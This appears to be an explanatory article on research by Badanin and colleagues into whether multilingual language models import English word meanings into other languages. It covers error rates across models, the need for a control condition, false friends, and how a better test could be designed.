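GPT-4o translated 100 English words with many meanings into nine languages. Sixteen models were then asked to give five meanings for each translated word, in the language of that word. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the meanings against dictionaries, and it agreed with native speakers about 77 per cent of the time. Averaged over the nine languages, it rejected about 23 per cent of the meanings from GPT-4.1 and about 23 per cent from Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 41 per cent from Llama 3.1 8B.

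Some of these errors did not come from English. Many words have fewer than five meanings, so the task forces a model to invent some. To estimate how many errors came from English, Badanin and colleagues translated the rejected meanings from Llama models into English and checked them against an English dictionary. The dictionary supported about 70 per cent of them.

That figure needs a control because the researchers picked the English words for their many meanings, so a fairly wide range of guesses would match an English dictionary entry. Checking the rejected French meanings against the dictionary entry for the Italian word would show how often a meaning fits another language by accident. The researchers did not repeat the check on the closed models, and they make no claim about what causes the errors inside a model.

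A model can make a clearly English error without translating anything while answering. It could have learned the odd use of *cravate* from poor translations in its French training text, which is compatible with separate stores. It could also have a shared concept whose boundaries follow the English word. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) favours this second kind of explanation for Llama 2, interpreting internal states that looked English as concepts biased towards English.

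False friends, which look alike in two languages but differ in meaning, test whether a model links words by their spelling. The German word *Angel* means a fishing rod, and a model that reads it as the English "angel" has probably relied on the spelling. Badanin and colleagues cite work in which models tended to prefer the meaning from the language with more training text. A test for an English pivot should therefore use words that look different in every language, such as *Quelle* and its Japanese equivalent.

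The test should also include words that are ambiguous only in some other language, such as Spanish. If a model working in German and Japanese confused the meanings of those Spanish words as often as it confused the meanings of ambiguous English words, English would not be playing a special role. The answers Badanin and colleagues collected could already show whether GPT-4.1 or Claude gives the same English-only meaning in French, Chinese and Hindi, but their analysis scores each language separately.
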